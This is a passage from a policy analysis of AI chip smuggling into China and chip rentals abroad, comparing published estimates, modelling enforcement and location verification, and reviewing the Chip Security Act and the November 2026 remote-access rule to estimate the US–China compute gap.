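The median rises from 600,000 to 900,000 because a high draw pulls the average up further than a low one pulls it down. Extreme results also become rarer. The chance of 1.6 million falls from one in three to one in nine because both draws must now be high. Epoch AI's interval narrows for the same reason, with its upper end falling from about nine or ten times its lower end to 5.5 times.

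Epoch AI averages draws from two estimates of the same quantity. A draw of 200,000 and a draw of 1.6 million can't both be right, and neither set of evidence supports their average. A more usual way to combine independent evidence about one number is to multiply the two probability curves, which favours totals that are plausible under both estimates. If each published estimate is treated as lognormal, this gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval from about 270,000 to 1.3 million. That is close to Epoch AI's result, so the choice of method matters less than the detection rate, though about 60,000 of the headline figure depends on how Epoch AI averaged the draws.

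Either method makes the interval too narrow if the two estimates share errors. Both estimates rely on some of the same reporting, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence.

Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures. For 2024, it assumed that smuggling followed H100 production three months earlier and spread the annual total across the quarters accordingly, so the steady rise during that year is not evidence that smuggling grew.

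### Comparing three estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They give a loose range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI reports their 90 per cent interval as about 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds its own simulation for 2025 to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares both estimates with Epoch AI's figures for the same years, using Epoch AI's conversions.

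| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

Part of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that about a third were A100s, each worth about 0.32 of an H100, and that the other 67 per cent were H100s and H200s. Epoch AI puts the H100 and H200 share at 83 per cent. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100 equivalents per chip implies a share closer to 30 per cent. Epoch AI's assumption has some support, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after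 and widely available model, and both of the largest alleged cases involve many B200s.

More than half of the difference between the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates comes from Epoch AI counting more chips, rather than from the mix of chips. If Epoch AI had used ChinaTalk's average power per chip for 2025, its estimate would still have been about 404,000.

ChinaTalk's total also contains a small inconsistency. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents, as if none were A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, the cumulative total would be about 415,000 instead of 452,000.

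ChinaTalk used news of the Supermicro case mainly to raise its minimum amount of smuggling, which increased its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The same case accounts for about 340,000 H100-equivalents in the simplified version of Epoch AI's diversion calculation, which scales the case by the detection rate. Both treatments are defensible, and the evidence available so far doesn't show which is better.

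All these figures assume that chips run at their full rated speed. Smuggled chips may deliver less, because Nvidia wouldn't service them if they broke down. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many of them are usable in large clusters, or how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The three medians for the same period lie within a factor of about one and a half of each other, but the estimates are mostly not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses their seller counts and volumes per seller. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If reporters in 2024 had overestimated how much a typical seller handled, all three estimates would be too high.

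An earlier forecast gives another reason for caution. In October 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) predicted that smugglers could bring in 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they attempted large-scale smuggling and governments took no new countermeasures. The 95 per cent interval ran from 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above that interval. The incentive to smuggle grew after the forecast because BIS banned the H800 and later restricted the H20, and because demand for chips was higher than expected. Even so, either the forecast's interval was too narrow or today's estimates are too high.

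Grunewald and Fist (2025) also appear to have misjudged how smuggling would develop. They thought it most likely that many small sellers would handle nearly all the trade, and gave only a 20 per cent chance that cloud companies buying in bulk would also play a major part in 2024. The Megaspeed allegation describes bulk buying of this kind. If it is true, a model built around small sellers would leave out much of the recent smuggling.

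Counting online listings provides a check that depends less on assumptions about annual sales. In December 2024, Grunewald and Fist found 57 Chinese listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers reported about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling individual chips reported about 400. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 chips on sale at one time. That is compatible with annual sales of 140,000, but they consider the data unreliable because some listings may be fake and the largest deals probably never appear online.

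The evidence therefore supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents much better than it supports the exact figure of 660,000. To measure smuggling directly, officials would have to inspect a random sample of exported chips and count how many were missing. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed such inspections when it forecast that only hundreds of chips would be smuggled in that year.

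## What enforcement can change

Nvidia no longer denies that smugglers bring its chips into China. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Most published estimates of the performance gap leave out how much smuggling better enforcement could stop. They assume either that the controls work or that enforcement stays at its present level.

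### Enforcement as three numbers

To include enforcement in an estimate, an analyst needs the share of diverted chips that officials or companies stop before delivery, the delay enforcement causes, and how much it adds to the final buyer's price. The share stopped differs from the detection rate, because charging a smuggler a year after delivery raises the detection rate but leaves the chips in China.

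If smugglers try to divert a certain number of chips in a year, then

chips delivered = chips attempted × (1 − share stopped)

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was that smugglers delivered 480,000 H100-equivalents. If enforcement was stopping 10 per cent of attempted shipments, smugglers attempted 533,000, and raising the share stopped to 50 per cent would cut deliveries to 267,000. If it was already stopping 40 per cent, they attempted 800,000, and raising the share to 50 per cent would cut deliveries only to 400,000. The benefit of a crackdown therefore depends on the share already being stopped, which nobody has measured.

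| Change | Deliveries, starting from 480,000 H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|
| Share stopped rises from 10% to 50% | 267,000 a year |
| Each delivery takes three months longer | 360,000 in the first year, then 480,000 again |
| Price rises by half and buyers spend the same total | 320,000 a year |

A delay lowers China's stock of chips once, by the amount that would have arrived in the meantime. It also makes each chip a little more dated when it arrives. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a three-month delay lowers a chip's speed relative to the best chip on sale by about 11 per cent.

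The price premium on smuggled chips is easier to estimate, though only roughly. Epoch AI converts smugglers' reported sales of $1 billion in mid-2025 to 44,000 H100-equivalents, or about $22,700 each. It converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, valued at the price paid outside China, to 141,000, or about $17,700 each. These figures imply a premium of 28 per cent, but the true premium could easily be half or double that, because Epoch AI had to assume prices and a mix of chips for both conversions. Scarcity can also raise prices without any change in enforcement.

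Even a rough premium limits how much enforcement can be stopping. A smuggler who pays for 100 chips and loses 22 of them must charge 28 per cent more for the other 78 just to break even. With a premium of 28 per cent, smugglers are therefore losing at most about a fifth of the chips they pay for, and probably fewer, because the premium also has to cover transport, legal risk and profit. If enforcement took half of their chips, the price would have to at least double. (This doesn't count orders that a supplier refuses before any money changes hands.)

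An estimate shouldn't treat the share of chips stopped and the price rise as separate reductions. If buyers have a fixed budget, losing half the chips to seizures doubles the price of each chip delivered. A model that halves deliveries for seizures and then halves them again for the price counts the same loss twice.

### From the sale to the final user

Licence review stops a chip only if someone applies for a licence, and a smuggler usually buys in a country where the seller doesn't need one. The November 2026 extension of the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries closes part of that loophole.

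Sellers also check their buyers, but they may never deal with the final user. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching that user. Most of these chips are also made outside the United States, where American officers have less chance to intercept them. Huang told senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them, but Nvidia could have been wrong about some customers.

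Officials can track a shipment after it leaves if they already suspect the buyer. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. Officials can also visit the buyer, and CNAS reports that BIS carried out about 1,000 of these end-use checks in 2021, nine-tenths of them after shipment. Prosecution comes last, and CNAS notes that uncovering a smuggling operation can take years.

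BIS, which enforces the controls, has a small budget. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that the bureau was set to get $235 million in a spending package before Congress. The servers in the Supermicro case were allegedly worth more than ten times as much. Witnesses at a House hearing on chipmaking equipment complained of staff shortages at the bureau, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

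More money would help most if BIS knew where to look. It has no reliable list of where exported chips are supposed to be, so the random inspections that CNAS proposed would depend on a new registry of owners. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, one random check misses them with probability 1 − N/S, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − N/S)^n. The number of checks needed to find at least one missing chip with confidence p is therefore

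n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, 229 random checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. CNAS proposes repeating the checks every six months, at a total cost of about $11 million a year. Nearly all of that is fixed, mainly salaries for 33 staff, so the cost per check would fall from about $22,000 at 500 checks a year to about $2,400 at 5,000.

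Those costs are for inspections in which owners mail their chips to a US office. CSET has since judged such inspections too insecure to rely on, and visits to data centres would presumably cost more.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would let officials check many chips without travelling. In the version CSET favours, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The message contains a random number, so the chip can't prepare its answer in advance, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key that identifies it.

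No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip can therefore be no further away than

distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an owner claims a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, or about 200 if the signal went through optical fibre, where it travels a third slower. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner couldn't fake the location by relaying the messages to a chip in China, because that would only make the reply slower.

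A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or in Malaysia on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, broken or switched off. The method can clear a chip of suspicion, but otherwise it gives investigators only a lead. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

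*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges that a chip's response delay is much harder to fake than a GPS position. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who copied it could answer from an ordinary computer in Malaysia while the chip worked in China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that security hardware of this kind should aim to reveal tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because no design can make tampering impossible.

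The system could be fairly cheap. IAPS thinks software alone could implement it on chips in the near future. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delays did. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, and says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost and risk would deter.

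In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

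Nvidia's later actions fit his account. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips, about 1 per cent of the Nvidia AI chips in Epoch AI's count, and that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

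Two other objections apply even if location checks are feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit a location feature built into every chip. That risk depends on the design, and a program that only answers timed messages gives attackers less to exploit than one that can switch a chip off. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is stronger, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

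### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congressional leaders then attached it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The act was not yet law on 9 December, when The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

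The act may require less than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the March version, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal delays and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits needn't be random, so an owner who knows the date can move evidence before the auditors arrive. CNAS's formula has the same weakness, because it works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose.

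The March version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a version with a 180-day limit. If the longer deadline applies and the bill passes in December 2026, an estimate should assume little effect before 2028.

By then, much of the smuggling will already have happened. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at 480,000 a year through 2027, the total would reach about 1.62 million. If the act halved smuggling from January 2028, the total at the end of that year would be 1.86 million instead of 2.1 million, only 11 per cent less.

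### How far smuggling could fall

Some analysts blame large-scale smuggling on a lack of will and funding. CNAS wrote in 2023 that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, and thought BIS could check for a large breach with about 5 per cent of its budget. Feith (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that recent smuggling showed the need for stronger rules and tighter enforcement.

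Others think some leakage is unavoidable. Feldgoise says preventing smuggling completely "would be impossible" and enforcement should aim to break up large smuggling rings. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips' likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi concludes that China has adapted to the controls by exploiting gaps between countries' enforcement systems.

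The two positions are closer than they sound if a few very large operations smuggle most of the chips. Two cases account for about 90% of the known smuggled H100-equivalents, so breaking up a few such operations could greatly reduce the total even if small dealers carried on. But large operations may dominate the known cases only because they are easier to find, in which case breaking up a few would reduce smuggling much less.

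Random inspections would help to show how many controlled chips are smuggled. If 5 million are abroad and smugglers have taken 450,000 of them, or 9 per cent, 25 checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. About 790 checks would be enough to estimate the missing share to within two percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. BIS made more end-use checks than that in 2021. Repeating the inspections in each region after a crackdown would show whether smuggling had fallen or moved to other countries.

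Black-market prices are an easier way to test whether tighter enforcement reduces supply. If it does, the premium on smuggled chips should rise and stay high, whereas if smugglers find new routes, the premium should fall back after a few months. Analysts would have to allow for changes in demand, since Chinese buyers will pay more for smuggled chips when they can't buy H200s legally and less when Huawei's chips improve.

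The number of prosecutions alone is a poor guide to how much smuggling takes place. If smugglers move 100,000 chips a year and investigators uncover a quarter of them, they find 25,000. A rise to 50,000 the next year could mean that smuggling has doubled or that investigators have become twice as effective. An analyst who still assumes a detection rate of 25 per cent will estimate 200,000 smuggled chips in both cases, and so may mistake better policing for more smuggling. This could soon happen. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Such rewards should bring in more tips even if smuggling stays the same.

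Sorting cases by shipment date makes it somewhat easier to tell whether smuggling or detection is increasing, because charges can come a year after the chips arrive. If detection is improving, investigators should catch schemes before they have moved as many chips, and the black-market premium should rise. Larger cases and a flat or falling premium would suggest more smuggling.

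## Chips rented in other countries

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, which they use remotely. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed this, even for chips that exporters could not lawfully ship to China. The best-chip gap was therefore one for a Chinese company willing to rent.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that export rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud. It took the same view in 2014. But since November 2023, companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent have needed a licence for advanced chips even outside China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore couldn't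 buy B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese company that had bought them.

### Location, owner and user

An analyst can assign a chip to a country by where it is, who owns it or who uses it. In this invented example, China's total depends heavily on that choice:

| Chips | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China, owned and used by Chinese companies | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
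| In Malaysia, owned and used by Chinese companies | – | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| In Malaysia, owned by American companies and rented to Chinese ones | – | – | 200,000 |
| In the US, owned by American companies and rented to Chinese ones | – | – | 50,000 |
| China's total | 500,000 | 600,000 | 850,000 |

Rented chips can distort the compute gap between countries if they are counted by owner instead of by user. Suppose that American companies own 2 million chips, rent 250,000 of them to Chinese companies and use the rest themselves, while Chinese companies own 600,000 and use them all. The gap is 3.3 by owner (2 million ÷ 600,000) but only 2.1 by user (1.75 million ÷ 850,000), because counting by user moves each rented chip from the American total to the Chinese one.

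Estimates based on imports count chips by location, so they miss everything below the first row. Counting by owner also misses rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to which companies can build advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Counting chips by user is therefore a better way to judge what a country's developers can do. Location still affects how secure their access is, because the US government can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia but can't recover a chip from Shenzhen.

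Users are also the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimated how much computing five American developers use, based on their disclosures about power capacity, financial filings and its own analysis of large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also discusses whether to count only the computing that a developer directly procures and controls. A similar question would arise for Alibaba, which develops models but also sells cloud computing to other companies.

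### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power China rents from US cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is based on Epoch AI's data, in which major American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It also allows for what American AI laboratories rent.

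The higher figure is best read as an upper bound, because it is more than three times the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China's AI industry needs in total, and American cloud providers have many other customers. The lower figure is much more plausible and is still about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

In principle, an analyst could estimate how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad by subtracting the chips in China from the total computing those companies use. ChinaTalk suggests using its estimate of demand in this way. But its separate estimate of supply is almost the same, so the subtraction would leave close to nothing. A 25 per cent error in the demand figure alone would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than the lower estimate for rented chips.

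Individual deals show that the true amount is well above zero. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install the 36,000 chips for research and development. They would provide between 80,000 and 90,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. But Aolani said at the time that it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4 per cent of the planned $2.5 billion. Counting the whole deal from its announcement in March 2026 would therefore have made an estimate for that month far too high.

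Alibaba, like ByteDance, trains advanced models in Southeast Asia on chips leased from non-Chinese operators, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Operators in Singapore said demand from Chinese companies had grown after Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. Limits on imports can therefore increase renting, and an estimate based on imports will count the whole fall in sales as lost computing power, even if rented chips replace some of it.

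Asia Times reports that Beijing's preference for domestic processors has also led many companies to look for Nvidia chips abroad. They can train a model on those chips and then run it on Chinese ones at home, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

Moving training data is not much of an obstacle to using chips rented abroad. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips.

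Data-centre construction gives a rough idea of how far renting could grow. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of capacity that companies were building in Malaysia over a few years. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, 3 gigawatts would power about 2 million H100s. Not all of that capacity is for Chinese customers, and some may never open. But construction has continued, and in August 2026 Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* reported that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

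A rented chip may be worth somewhat less than one the user owns. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that tenants may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new systems. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips, suggests that this is a minor handicap for a tenant with a large, long contract. The greater risk for a Chinese tenant is losing access altogether.

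### The November 2026 rule

BIS moved to restrict such rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. Suppliers need a licence for exports of advanced chips, and for later transfers abroad, when they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

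A volume of chips is "significant" if their total processing performance (TPP) scores add up to more than 12 million. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips.

A separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exclusion for companies with a US headquarters depends on monthly reports.

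The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the restriction on data centres, giving online retailers and social media companies as examples of users. These systems choose which products or videos to show each person, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. The exemption covers only this use, so ByteDance can't rely on it to train a chatbot.

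The following cases show how the requirements fit together. Each assumes that the operator has no other Chinese customers.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese company rents 700 H200s in Japan to Alibaba | No, because the total is below 12 million TPP |
| It rents 2,000 H200s to Alibaba to train a language model | Yes, because of the customer |
| It rents 2,000 H200s to Alibaba to recommend products to shoppers | No, because of the exemption |
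| A Malaysian company imports H200s to serve Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company imports H200s into Malaysia to serve American customers | No, if the required reports are made |
| An American company imports H200s into Malaysia and rents 2,000 to Alibaba to train a language model | Yes, because of the customer |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat could deter an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but is much less likely to deter one that already has all the chips it needs.

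The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required licences worldwide, with exceptions for favoured buyers and small orders, and controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, so the rescission barely changes estimates of actual chip flows. Forecasts that assumed it would limit Malaysia's imports from 2025 were already wrong.

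Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit for the small-order exception as 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half of that, though it applies to the computing a data centre provides, not to a buyer's annual purchases.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives about 758 H200s (TPP 15,832) or about 214 B300s (TPP 56,000). The table also shows how long each group would take to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2023, if the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed.

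| Chip | Number at the threshold | Combined 8-bit operations per second | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 758 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 193 days |
| B300 | 214 | 0.96 × 10^18 | 300 days |
| Rubin | 86 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 193 days |

The B300s take longer because their TPP comes from their 4-bit speed, which doesn't help with 8-bit training. Training at 16 bits would take just over a year on the H200s.

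DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, so 758 H200s could do this work in about five months. A developer could therefore still train a respectable model of two years ago without exceeding the threshold, but a run of 10^26 operations would take the same H200s more than five years.

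The threshold is also small compared with the known deals. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the threshold. Even the 300 servers in the hard-drive story would reach three times the threshold if they contained H100s.

### The rule in an estimate

The rule should change China's total by user much more than its total by owner or location. A simple way to model the effect is

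computing still rented = R × (x + (1 − x) × k)

where R is the amount that Chinese companies rented before the rule, x is the share that is exempt or below the threshold, and k is the share of the rest that continues, either under a licence or through evasion. Suppose that R is 670,000 H100-equivalents and x is 30 per cent. If k is 20 per cent, Chinese companies keep about 295,000. If k is 80 per cent, they keep about 576,000. There is no good evidence yet for either x or k.

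How BIS decides on licenses may matter most for k. It will review applications case by case and hasn't set a presumption of denial, so it could approve most large rentals or almost none. Politics could influence the decisions. BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another body write a BIS rule. On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump also suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

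A Chinese developer could get around the knowledge standard by renting through a chain of resellers. An operator who sees only the last reseller may not realise who the real user is, and Nvidia's location checks wouldn't reveal it. Suppliers can't avoid the standard simply by not asking questions, because under US export rules knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to investigate whether a customer has Chinese owners, including indirect ones.

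A developer could also split its rentals among providers. Renting 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected companies would give it 7,000 chips while keeping each provider below the threshold. That would work for separate experiments or for running finished models, but it would be much less useful for one large training run. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, and connecting the sites closely enough to avoid this might make them "linked". Splitting a project as large as ByteDance's would take more than a hundred providers.

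Data centres inside the United States may be another gap. The Information reported some years ago that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that US rules allowed Chinese companies to use such chips in the United States. The new rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and its summary refers to "overseas data centers", so a chip that never leaves the United States seems to fall outside it.

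Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access directly, even when no hardware is exported or transferred.

Supporters welcomed the November rule but did not claim that it solves the problem. John Moolenaar called it "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster are more critical and think some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal can be disputed. They advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change either.

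BIS didn't quantify the problem when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Licence applications could provide the first official figures for the operators that apply. Until the February deadline, estimates should assume that most existing rentals continue. Chips that Chinese tenants then give up will remain available to others. If American companies rent them, US compute use will rise as Chinese use falls, widening the gap between the two countries.

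## Adding the sources up into a national compute gap

Chinese companies get computing power from four sources, and China's side of the national compute gap is their sum:

China's capacity = legal imports + domestic chips + smuggled chips + rented chips

Analysts convert all four into one unit, usually H100-equivalents, and divide American capacity by the total. Some chips are broken, scrapped or waiting for work, so a fuller version adjusts each source:

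useful capacity = chips acquired × share still in service × share of time in use

Each chip should count only once, so a rented chip included in China's total should be subtracted from the American total. Smuggled memory inside a Huawei Ascend chip is already counted in China's domestic chips.

A total can be a stock, meaning all the chips a country holds on one date, or a flow, meaning the chips it adds during a period. The stock better indicates what a country's developers can do now. The flow changes sooner when rules or factories change, and the stock then changes gradually as a result.

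### The stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI describes the publicly alleged smuggling, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, as about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million. If smugglers added s million, the gap shrinks to 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + s) of its size without smuggling. This factor doesn't depend on how many chips American companies own, because that number cancels out.

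Calculating the gap requires an American total. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter, which implies a world total of about 20 million. (Epoch AI's first count of chip sales gave a lower world total, somewhat above 15 million.) On the 20 million figure, the five companies owned about 14.2 million. xAI had roughly as much as the median estimate for smuggling, which brings the American total to about 15 million.

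| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | China's total | Factor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.29 million | 1.49 million | 0.81 | 10.1 |
| 0.66 million (median) | 1.86 million | 0.65 | 8.1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 0.43 | 5.4 |

The American figure is probably too low, because it leaves out smaller owners such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups them with owners in third countries under "Other", a category that holds a "significant minority" of the world's chips. If about half of that category is American, the American total is closer to 17 million and the median gap is 9.1.

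Other published ratios are close to these. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put US capacity at roughly ten times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at nine times.

Counting rented chips lowers the ratio further. The lower estimate is that Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from American cloud providers. Moving these from the American total to the Chinese one cuts the median ratio from 8.1 to 5.7. The upper estimate of about 9 million would leave China with nearly twice as much computing power as the United States, which is another reason to disregard it.

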